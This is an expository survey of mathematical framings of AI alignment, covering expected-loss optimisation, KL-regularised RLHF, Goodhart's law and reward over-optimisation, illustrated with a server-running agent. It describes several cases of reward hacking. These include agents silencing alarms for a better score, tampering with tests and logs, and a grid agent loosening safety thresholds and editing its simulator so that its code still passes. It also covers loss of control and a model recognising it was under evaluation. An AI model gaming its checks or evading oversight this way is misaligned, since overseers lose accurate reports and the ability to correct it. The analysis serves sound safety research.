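# Formal framings of AI alignment: optimisation, control and robust decision-making

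## What it means to put alignment into mathematics

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, define it as creating or modifying AI to meet "intended behaviour, goals, and values", and add that current work tends to concentrate on behaviour. The definition does not specify whose intentions count. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. The values of these entities can differ. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that a system that is well aligned with its developer may refuse its user's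 instructions.

Researchers have expressed alignment mathematically in at least three ways. In the optimisation framing, alignment means minimising the average loss across possible outcomes, where loss is a number measuring how bad an outcome is. The control framing treats an AI system as something to steer by measuring and correcting, much as an autopilot steers an aircraft. The robust decision-making framing comes from fields such as climate planning, where people must make decisions even though they cannot agree on the probabilities.

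Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that much alignment research, including technical work, does not go beyond observations about particular models, which makes results hard to generalise and methods hard to compare. Stating a problem mathematically helps because researchers have to make their assumptions explicit. However, a mathematical guarantee covers only what they have managed to specify.

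### One company, one agent

Suppose a company has 2,000 servers and a team of engineers who keep them running, and it must decide whether to let an AI agent do that work.

In the usual technical sense, an agent is anything that perceives and acts, including a thermostat. Bengio and colleagues use "AI agent" more narrowly, for a system that can plan towards goals, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. The company's candidate is an agent in both senses. It perceives load figures, error logs and alarms, and it can restart a machine, move jobs between machines, install a patch, delete old files or change who has access to what.

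The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into its next action, or into probabilities for its possible next actions. "Restart any machine that has been silent for a minute" is a complete policy, though not a good one. In an agent built on a language model, the model's trained parameters and the software around it determine the policy. Nobody writes it out, and people learn about it mostly by watching what the agent does.

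The true objective is what the company wants: customers get their service, their data stays safe and intact, the electricity bill is affordable, and the engineers can step in when they need to. *U*(π) denotes how well a policy π meets that standard. No one can compute *U*, and it includes some things the company would realise it wanted only after losing them.

So the company needs a proxy reward, *R*(π), a stand-in for *U* that a machine can compute. Suppose it picks the share of minutes in which no alarm is open. A policy of finding and repairing each fault might score 98%, while a policy of switching off the alarm system would score 100%. The second policy is therefore better according to *R*, even though it is a disaster according to *U*. Most of the technical trouble in alignment comes from policies that the two functions rank differently.

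### Wiener's warning and Russell's standard model

The worry predates machine learning as a working technology. Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, he warned that people who hand a task to a machine had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire" (Wiener, 1960). One of his examples was a machine trained on war games. If the rules for victory in the game differ from what a country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. In modern terms, the rules are a proxy reward that differs from the true objective.

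Wiener limited his warning to machines that people cannot efficiently interfere with once they have started them, because the action is so fast and irrevocable that nobody has the data to intervene before it is over. In his example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity bankrupts its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory had the wrong objective, but the owner was ruined because he discovered this too late.

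Wiener also did not think that an off switch would be enough. He compared the human overseer to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he cannot sense where his limbs are. The company with the servers can cut off its agent's access at any moment, but that is little use if the agent has already deleted the backups, or if it has silenced the only alarms that would have revealed the problem.

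The essay also contains an early objection to worst-case reasoning, which is relevant to the robust framing. Wiener argued that Nelson beat the continental navies by correctly judging how inexperienced they were. If Nelson had assumed they would use the best possible strategy, Wiener thought, he would have ended up in a long, indecisive conflict that he might have lost.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, applied the same warning to the foundations of his own field. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he uses the name "standard model" for the assumption that people define an objective and the machine does the rest. The clearest example is reinforcement learning, in which designers supply a reward function and a discount factor (a number that makes later rewards count for less), and the system learns a policy that maximises the expected discounted sum of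 rewards. Russell finds the same pattern outside AI, where control theorists minimise cost functions, statisticians minimise expected loss, operations researchers maximise rewards and economists maximise utility. These problems are closely related mathematically, since maximising a reward is the same as minimising its negative.

Russell objects that outside the laboratory people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. He adds that a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective can be expected to gather resources and defend itself against interference, because interference would lower its score. If he is right, the two halves of Wiener's warning are connected, because a machine given the wrong purpose tends to stop people from correcting it.

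Russell's everyday example is a social media recommendation algorithm that maximises clicks and, he writes, will learn to make people more predictable in their clicking. He cites a magazine article for this, not an experiment, and says only that the effect "may be" adding to polarisation. Burden and colleagues grant that most present-day systems learn by maximising an expected reward or minimising an expected loss, but they doubt that intelligence requires behaving as a maximiser, since people do not obviously do so. The claim that a system trained on a score will defend that score needs a separate argument. The simpler part of the critique, that written objectives are usually incomplete, does not depend on that claim.

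### What a framing has to settle

To write the server decision down as mathematics, the company has to specify what it is choosing, what it does not know, what counts as success, and when it can still correct a mistake. The last is easy to overlook, but it changes the problem. Russell notes that if nobody could ever learn more about the true objective, one could replace the uncertain objective with its average and optimise that. If more evidence may arrive, this replacement is no longer valid, because a good policy has to be able to respond to that evidence.

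In the optimisation framing, the designer chooses a policy, usually during training. A probability distribution describes everything unknown, and success means finding the policy with the lowest expected loss, which is the average badness of outcomes over that distribution. Corrections come mainly through more training, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward learned from people's judgements.

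In the control framing, the company chooses a controller, which is a rule that uses the latest measurements of a system to set the next correction. Engineers call the system being controlled the plant. The unknowns are outside disturbances and errors in the company's assumptions about how the plant behaves. The controller succeeds if it keeps the plant near a target or always within a safe set of states. It makes corrections continually while the plant runs.

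In the robust framing, the company chooses among arrangements such as full autonomy, an engineer's approval for every deletion, or no agent at all. It lists the models and objectives it considers possible, without assigning them probabilities, and looks for an arrangement with acceptable results across the list. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also recommends designing plans to adjust as new information comes in, so corrections happen at review points between stages.

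### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

The company faces different kinds of uncertainty. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, proposed calling measurable uncertainty "risk" and keeping the word "uncertainty" for the rest. Disk failure is a risk in his sense. If records show that 2% of disks fail each year and the company owns 5,000, it should expect about 100 failures and can stock spares to match.

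Ambiguity arises when the probabilities are themselves uncertain. Suppose that the agent completes 1,000 trial tasks without a destructive mistake. Its true rate of such mistakes could be zero, but an agent with a rate of 0.3% would still complete the trial without one about one time in twenty, so the company can't comfortably rule out that rate. At 200 tasks a day, it would mean about four destructive mistakes a week.

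*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) gave the classic reason to doubt that ambiguity is just risk with less certain probabilities. Its best-known thought experiment uses an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black and yellow in unknown proportion. When offered a prize for correctly betting on the colour of a drawn ball, many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". If they were working from probabilities, the first preference would mean they think red is more likely than black, and the second would mean the opposite, since yellow appears in both bets and cancels out. No single assignment of probabilities fits both preferences. Ellsberg described these choices as deliberate and orderly, and as following a simple decision rule that does not maximise any expected value.

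Under deep uncertainty, unlike in the urn example, people may not agree on what is in front of them. RAND defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the model of how the system works, the probabilities to put into it, or how to value the outcomes. The company's engineers may dispute whether the trial tasks resemble live operation, and if the tasks don't, the 0.3% figure has no bearing on live operation.

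That dispute is ongoing in AI testing. Bengio and colleagues report that when the evaluation organisation Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's output often included statements that it was being tested, and Apollo concluded that its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of actual alignment. A thousand more such trials would narrow the range of plausible failure rates, but would not settle whether the trials measure the right thing, or whether a leak of customer records is worse than a week without service.

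The border is not sharp. Disagreement about probabilities alone is enough to meet RAND's definition, so two people who disagree about the probabilities in Ellsberg's urn would qualify. The company could also write down its best guess at every probability and every value, then average as usual. The main disagreement between the optimisation and robust framings is whether it should.

### Three meanings of "control"

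Writers on AI safety use the word "control" in three senses, and the control framing uses only the engineering one. Bengio and colleagues write that control in engineering usually means managing a system's behaviour to achieve a desired outcome despite disturbances and uncertainties. Perrier wants control theory at the centre of alignment research. The theory presupposes that somebody has chosen the desired outcome, so a controller can work perfectly and still produce the wrong result, like a thermostat set to the wrong temperature.

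The "control problem" is an older and looser phrase for the difficulty of keeping very capable AI in check. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Russell's "problem of control" and today's "loss of control" refer to the same difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it more concretely as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

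Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that this literature seldom defines control before discussing its loss. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They borrow from control theory but find the engineering definitions too narrow for social life, where a schoolteacher can be in control of a class without any physical mechanism. Under their definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it. For example, if the company's agent muddles the access permissions so badly that nobody can restore service, the company has lost control of its servers even though no one else has gained it.

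"AI control" is a research programme that aims for safety even if the model is misaligned. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* notes, however, that researchers dispute whether safety measures can be sufficient for highly capable systems.

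## Alignment as minimising an expected loss

The optimisation framing fits in one line of mathematics. Let *x* be a situation the agent may face, *D* the probability distribution over those situations, and ℓ(π, *x*) the loss of policy π in situation *x*. The designer's problem is then to

minimise over π: E[ℓ(π, *x*)], with *x* ~ *D*

E stands for the average over *D*. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) fits the main stages of language-model training into this formula. In pre-training, the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the text that comes next. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss measures how far the model's predictions are from labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, *x* is a prompt or task, and the loss is the negative of the expected reward.

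Both ℓ and *D* have to be chosen, and the choice can change which agent has the lowest expected loss. Suppose that the company's servers run normally on 999 nights in 1,000, and that on the remaining night a database is corrupt. Agent A has a loss of 1.0 on a normal night and 50 on the bad one, while agent B has losses of 1.1 and 5. The averages are about 1.05 for A and 1.10 for B, so A comes out ahead even though its loss on the bad night is ten times higher. If the company decides that losses on the bad night should count ten times as much, the averages become about 1.50 and 1.15, and B comes out ahead. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua similarly point out that when a car is trained to imitate human drivers, slightly better predictions on wide, easy roads can outweigh much worse behaviour in a rare hazard.

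### The objective used on language models

In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from the comparisons to give each answer a score. Training then adjusts the language model to

maximise E[*r*(*y*)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

Here *y* is an answer to a given prompt, π(*y*) is the probability that the model gives that answer, and *r*(*y*) is the answer's score. The reference policy π_ref is usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The KL divergence is the average, over answers from π, of log(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)). It is zero when the two policies are identical, and large when π often gives answers that are rare under π_ref. The positive number β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

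OpenAI used this objective to train InstructGPT, according to *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025). *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the objective keeps the same form when the reward *r* comes from an automatic check of correctness instead of human preferences.

The objective has an exact solution:

π(*y*) = π_ref(*y*)·exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

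*Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) gives a short proof that uses the solution to rewrite the objective as a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and the solution. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best π is the solution itself. *EXACT* (2026), which credits the result to Rafailov and colleagues (2023), adds that the maximiser is unique for any β above zero.

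The optimal policy is therefore the reference policy reweighted towards high scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as β approaches zero, the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring answers that the reference policy could already produce. An answer with a reference probability of exactly zero stays at zero however high its score. In practice, common training algorithms only approximate this optimum.

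### A worked example with three answers

Suppose an alarm goes off on one of the company's servers and the model can propose restarting the service, repairing the fault or silencing the alarm. Their reference probabilities are 0.70, 0.299 and 0.001. The proxy rewards are 1, 2 and 6, because the score counts minutes without an open alarm, while the true values are 1, 2 and −5. Putting these numbers into the solution gives:

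| Setting | Restart | Repair | Silence alarm | Average proxy reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 70.0% | 29.9% | 0.1% | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| β = 2 | 58.1% | 40.9% | 1.0% | 1.46 | 1.35 |
| β = 1 | 42.1% | 48.9% | 8.9% | 1.94 | 0.95 |
| β = 0.5 | 2.8% | 8.9% | 88.3% | 5.51 | −4.21 |

A little optimisation helps: at β = 2 the model repairs more faults, and it still silences the alarm too rarely to cancel the gain. As β falls further, the proxy reward keeps rising while the true value falls. Theorems on over-optimisation address how general this pattern is, but simple arithmetic shows why the change can be abrupt. Each extra point of proxy reward multiplies an answer's odds by exp(1/β). Silencing the alarm scores four points more than repairing the fault, so its odds relative to repair are multiplied by about 7 at β = 2, by 55 at β = 1 and by nearly 3,000 at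 β = 0.5. Silencing was initially 299 times rarer than repair, so of these three values only β = 0.5 makes it the more likely answer.

Repeatedly resetting the reference policy may undo a cautious choice of β. Suppose the company trains at β = 2, adopts the result as its new reference policy, and trains again. In theory, it now has the β = 1 row of the table, and after four rounds it has the β = 0.5 row. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives the rule that *k* rounds at β act like one round at β/*k*. In its experiments, the rule held for the reward model's score, but the true reward was significantly higher with repeated resets than with a lower β. The formula cannot explain that difference, so the result must depend on how training proceeds as well as on the optimum it approaches.

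### Three sources of error

A trained model may behave badly because the loss was wrong, the data was poor or the model picked up a goal in training, and each cause needs a different fix.

The score of 6 for silencing the alarm is a wrong loss. Better optimisation makes the outcome worse, and collecting more scores of the same kind doesn't help. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua count a badly chosen *D* as part of the same problem. Their example is a cow detector trained and tested on pictures of cows in grassy fields. It may rely on the grass and miss a cow standing on sand.

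A loss can also be right in principle but estimated from too little data. The reference policy proposes silencing the alarm once in 1,000 answers. If people rate 1,000 of its answers, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains this proposal, and the reward model then scores it by extrapolating from ratings of other answers. Training at a low β may still push the model towards it. More data would help here, particularly if the company deliberately looks for rare answers.

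The remaining possibility is that the model learns a goal other than minimising the loss, even though the loss is right and the data are plentiful. Suppose the company scores its agent in training by carefully auditing customers' service, and the status dashboard is accurate throughout. An agent that aims to keep the dashboard green gets the same loss as one that aims to keep customers served. The two agents behave differently only when the dashboard breaks. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal.

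Hubinger and colleagues introduced the field's usual terms for this in 2019. Outer alignment means that the loss captures what people want, and inner alignment means that the trained model pursues what the loss rewards. The expected-loss formula has no term for the model's goal, so it gives the two dashboard agents the same loss as long as *D* contains no broken dashboards. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) makes the related observation that most alignment methods work by shaping the training data, and so program a model's behaviour only indirectly.

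### When feedback confuses means with ends

The loss can still be wrong when the reward is learned from people's choices instead of written by hand. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, begin with the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If an assistant wrongly assumes she likes them, it will cook more vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

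They then use a three-state example to show how much harm this confusion can cause. An agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. When it tries to move on, it reaches an intermediate state, where the reward is −1, with only a small probability ε. From there it can stay put or go on to the goal, which gives a large reward *M* and returns it to the common state. The best policy is always to try to move on.

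With ε = 0.01 and *M* = 20, the best policy earns about 0.19 per step on average. Suppose the learned reward is correct except at the intermediate state, where it is 1 instead of −1 because people value being close to the goal. Under the learned reward, staying there forever earns 1 per step, while pursuing the goal earns about 0.21. An agent that maximises the learned reward therefore stays, and its true average is −1 per step, the worst that any policy can achieve. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing means with ends even slightly, in a fixed proportion, leads to this result once *M* is large enough and ε small enough.

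They also show how the mixing can arise. They model people who compare short pieces of behaviour partly by where each is likely to lead, which seems a natural way to judge. The standard learning method assumes that people count only the rewards within each piece. When each piece is a single step, the method learns the long-run value of each state instead of the reward, even with unlimited data. With longer pieces, it learns a mixture of the two. Because the error is in the model of human feedback, collecting more comparisons would only make the company more confident in the wrong reward.

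The theorems about severe failure cover only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work. They point to a real case in an earlier study of Atari games by Ibarz and colleagues. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. It kept collecting learned reward on the rung, whereas finishing the level would have ended the game. A task is vulnerable when the agent can reach the real reward only rarely and can linger at a promising but unrewarding stage on the way. A server agent that earns credit for diagnosing faults could meet both conditions.

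### What the framing does well

The expected-loss formula approximately describes what training does, so results about the formula have some bearing on real systems. It also makes progress measurable. Averaging the loss over fresh examples gives an estimate of the expected loss, which teams can check for each other even if they disagree on other questions. In some tasks, the proxy and the true objective coincide. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua note that this is the case when the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem and a sound proof checker decides success.

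A loss also makes trade-offs explicit. If a hospital thinks that missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, it can write down 99 and let others dispute the number. But training on that number may not produce the best classifier. In *Misaligned by Design* (2025), Autor, Caplin and colleagues trained some chest X-ray classifiers with the 99-to-1 weights in the loss. They trained others with an ordinary loss and then adjusted the predictions to reflect the weights. The second method gave a lower weighted loss in all five runs, by 7% on average. In a similar test with pictures of cats, the gain was 27%.

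Their explanation is that the weights push every prediction towards pneumonia, so learning to tell the X-rays apart reduces the loss by less. Leaving the weights out altogether was worse than training with them, so the hospital still needs the weight of 99 but needs to apply it later. The model had no goal of its own and the hospital stated its objective correctly, but training on that objective still taught the model less about telling the X-rays apart.

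### Does a suitable loss exist?

All of this assumes that what people want can be put into a single number. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, dispute this because people's preferences can be incomplete. Someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom may not prefer either, yet may not regard them as equally good. If the two were equally good, a slightly better-paid job in one of the countries would settle the choice, and it may well not. Scoring each option with a single number cannot represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is higher. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds that the people who rate answers for AI training generally have to pick one. They cannot reply that the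 answers are incomparable, so the training data does not record when they are.

Defenders of a single score traditionally answer that anyone with incomplete preferences can be exploited. Suppose an agent cannot compare a painting with either £10 or £9. It may swap £10 for the painting, then the painting for £9, and so lose £1. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite replies by Thornley and Petersen, who point out that the agent can protect itself by never accepting something worse than an option it has already turned down. In this example, it gave up £10, so it would refuse £9. This seems to defeat the claim that a rational agent must have a single score, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to build agents without one at scale.

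Preferences also change, and an AI system can change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob would now rate this at −100, but once converted he would rate it at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them counts the −100 once and the +100 at every later step, so over more than two steps its best policy is to convert him. Scoring every step by his initial preferences would protect him, but if he began as a believer, the same rule would keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of alignment for such cases, and each either risked unwanted influence or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only optimal policy. They remain cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having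 solved this problem.

Different people's preferences can also conflict in ways that no score can represent. Suppose a third of users rank three answers in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A reward that matched these majorities would have to rank A above itself. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) examines such loops, known as Condorcet cycles, as a limit on what reward models can represent. Written principles face the same limit if training reduces them to one score per answer. *Institutional AI* (2026) says this happens in Constitutional AI, which trains models with feedback based on a list of principles.

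In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) objects on moral grounds that maximising a reward suits rights less well than it suits theories such as utilitarianism, which judge actions by the total good they produce. A right is meant to hold even when breaking it would raise the total. He also doubts that learning from behaviour could solve this problem, because what people choose may be wrong.

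### The optimiser's replies

The mildest reply is that many jobs don't require a theory of human values. Even Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single reward for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or solving maths homework, where people readily weigh quality against cost or correctness against length. Restarting a stalled service is probably one of these tasks, but deciding which customers lose access during a shortage is not.

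Designers who expect a wider role for the agent can keep several objectives and combine them with weights. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) identifies two problems with this approach: a high score for helpfulness can make up for a severe violation of safety, and some reasonable compromises are never chosen. Suppose three policies score 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4 on speed and safety. If the weights add up to 1, one of the extreme policies always gets at least 5, while the balanced one gets 4. Tossing a coin each night to choose between the extremes would average 5 on each objective, but safety would score 0 on about half the nights, which is unsuitable for a company that needs some safety every night.

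Constraints deal with this more directly. The designer maximises speed only among policies that meet a minimum standard of safety, and so rejects any policy below that standard, however fast it is. Gabriel calls constrained optimisation perhaps the most promising approach to respecting rights, but notes that designers must specify the constraints fully in advance and that the resulting systems tend to satisfy them only approximately.

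Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua extend the idea to a large collection of requirements, each with its own loss, distribution of situations and threshold for acceptable loss. The aim is to minimise the probability that the system fails a requirement drawn at random. Doing better than the threshold on one requirement cannot offset a failure on another. The method also includes a test of the finished agent. If the company draws 120 requirements and tries the agent on 35 fresh cases of each, with losses between 0 and 1, an agent that exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on more than 5% of all requirements has at most a 5% chance of passing all 120.

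That guarantee covers only the distribution from which the company drew its requirements. They say it is still an open problem to determine when success on the requirements used in training carries over to others. The trade-offs also remain. An agent that fails one grave requirement scores better than an agent that fails two trivial ones, unless the company gives the grave one more weight in the distribution.

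Another reply is to leave the system uncertain about the objective, which gives it a reason to keep learning what people want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would go further and change the target, so that a general-purpose assistant follows standards for what a good assistant does, negotiated and agreed by the people affected. An optimiser could still turn those standards into losses and thresholds, but only after people had agreed on them.

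## What happens when a proxy is optimised hard

Optimising the company's score a little improved its agent, and optimising it further led the agent to silence the alarms. Goodhart's law is the claim that measures in general go wrong like this. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That is too strong as it stands, since plenty of targets stay useful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out when it holds by writing the proxy as a sum:

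*M* = *G* + ξ

*G* is a policy's true value, *M* is its proxy reward, and the error ξ is the amount by which *M* exceeds *G*. Optimising means keeping only the policies whose *M* is above some threshold, then raising the threshold. This helps if the average *G* of the remaining policies rises.

### Thin and heavy tails

Suppose that *G* and ξ are independent across the policies the company might choose, and that both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They have the same distribution and add up to *M*, so on average each accounts for half of it:

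E[*G* | *M* = *m*] = *m*/2

If the company tries 1,000 random policies and keeps the one with the highest score, it can expect a score of about 4.6 and a true value of about 2.3. With a million policies, the figures are about 6.9 and 3.4. The expected score is twice the expected true value, but more selection always raises the expected true value.

This changes if extreme errors are much more common than extreme true values. A distribution that often produces extreme values, such as the Cauchy distribution, has a heavy tail. The Cauchy distribution looks like a bell curve in the middle, but a standard Cauchy variable exceeds 10 about 3% of the time, which a standard normal variable practically never does. The table compares the two kinds of error, with *G* normal and independent of the error in both cases.

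| Proxy reward | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

With Cauchy errors, a policy that scores 10 is on average worse than one that scores 2, because a score of 10 is far more likely to come from an extreme error than from an outstanding policy. As the score rises further, the expected true value returns to 0, the same as for a policy picked at random, so selecting on the score neither helps nor harms the company.

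It can do harm if the error depends on the goal. Skipping safety checks, for example, could make the service worse and the score more flattering at the same time. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that when *G* and ξ are normal but related, the expected true value of high-scoring policies grows in proportion to the score, with slope

(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

Here *a* and *b* are the variances of *G* and ξ, and *c* is their covariance, which is negative if worse policies tend to get larger errors. If *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, the slope is −0.25, and a policy that scores 10 has an expected true value of −2.5. Thin tails alone therefore do not make optimisation safe. Majka and El-Mhamdi rule out this case by assuming that the goal varies more than the error, which makes the slope positive.

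They distinguish four outcomes as the threshold rises:

- No Goodhart effect: *G* approaches its maximum, and *M* remains correlated with it.
- Benign: *G* still approaches its maximum, but among the top policies the correlation between *M* and *G* falls to zero. Independent normal errors have this effect.
- Weak: the average *G* stays below some level short of its maximum, as with the Cauchy errors.
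- Strong: *G* falls to its minimum.

Their example of the strong outcome has a goal *G* that is never negative and averages 1, and errors that tend to be larger when *G* is closer to zero. If the chance of an error above *x* falls as 1/*x*², policies that score above 100 have an average true value of about 0.0001. If it falls as 1/*x*³, a lighter tail, the average is about 0.000001. The lighter tail makes things worse because a huge error is then even stronger evidence that *G* is tiny. When errors are independent of the goal, a heavier tail does more damage, so we need to know both the tail of the error and how the error relates to the goal.

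### The case for a limit on optimisation

Nobody has measured these distributions for a real objective. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that this is a reason to cap the optimisation of general-purpose AI.

Maier and colleagues reject what they call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the belief that training produces a model that actually minimises its loss. They argue that it is almost surely false because a network of limited size may be unable to represent the best solution, a finite dataset does not fully describe the situations the model will face, and training stops before it finds the best solution available. The loss also only approximates what the developer wants. These errors leave a gap between *M* and *G*, and nobody can work out its shape because nobody can write *G* down. They conclude that developers cannot locate the turning point in advance,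 that the strong outcome is a plausible default for general-purpose systems, and that developers need a principled limit on optimisation. They suggest stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the size of the model.

The argument for a safety margin is better supported than the claim about the default. Maier and colleagues reason plausibly that the error can grow along any of the many dimensions the proxy ignores, but the theorems they cite cover only particular families of distributions. Someone who does not know the tail of the error cannot conclude that it is heavy. The three gaps in training also don't all have the same effect, since early stopping, which deliberately leaves the loss above its minimum, is one of the remedies Maier and colleagues give.

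A company can notice the turning point without having predicted it. If it audits its service at every stage of training, it can see true performance start to fall and go back to an earlier version. This works only if the agent can't influence the audits and the first serious mistake is reversible, and Wiener worried that these conditions might not hold.

### Gao's experiment

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured a turning point directly. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and defined its scores as the true value. The gold model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those choices.

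They then optimised GPT-3 language models against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the model writes *n* answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The researchers measured how far each method had moved from the starting policy by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

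best-of-*n*: *d*(α − γ*d*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(α − γ log *d*)

The constant α determines how fast the gold score rises initially, and γ determines how fast over-optimisation reduces the gain. Both depend on the proxy. On the best-of-*n* curve, the gain peaks at *d* = α/(2γ) and falls to zero at twice that distance. On the reinforcement learning curve, it falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

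Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data with *n* up to 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results for *n* up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one. Raising the KL penalty made training settle earlier but did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, so it acted much like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their training settings.

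The fall in gold score also rules out the simplest theory, in which the proxy's errors are normally distributed and independent of the goal, because the true value would then keep rising with the proxy score. The errors in this experiment must have had heavier tails, depended on the goal or departed from that theory in some other way. The experiment is limited because the gold model and the proxies shared an architecture, and a proxy may differ from another network in milder ways than it would differ from people.

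Later work suggests the pattern also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a language model directly on preference comparisons. With GPT-4's judgements standing in for the true value, the reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

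Gao's models could only write text. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey what happens as models gain more ways to raise a score. They divide reward hacking, which means raising the proxy reward without achieving the intended goal, into four levels: exploiting superficial features such as length, fabricating reasoning, exploiting a judge's blind spots, and tampering with the tests or logs. They attribute all four to compressing complicated human aims into a simple score, which can give good and bad behaviour the same reward.

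### How much information a safe proxy needs

If compression is the problem, designers could try to put more information into the score. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a lower bound on how much information they would need.

The theorem is about consequentialist objectives, which score the outcome and ignore how the agent brought it about. Training a system to imitate a doctor's actions does not use such an objective. Consequentialist objectives are attractive because designers can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. The paper's example of the danger is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator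 so that its code still passes.

In the formal model, the true reward of every outcome lies between −1 and 1. The designers fix a proxy reward before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns the environment perfectly and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold *V*†, which they set between two baselines. The contemporary value *V*₀ is the best expected true reward of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a robot with an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value *V̄* is the true reward a fully capable agent achieves when it optimises the best reward function that designers could choose without such information. A superintelligent robot that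 maximises an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world beyond recognition. The paper assumes that the primordial value is close to 0 and the contemporary value is well above it.

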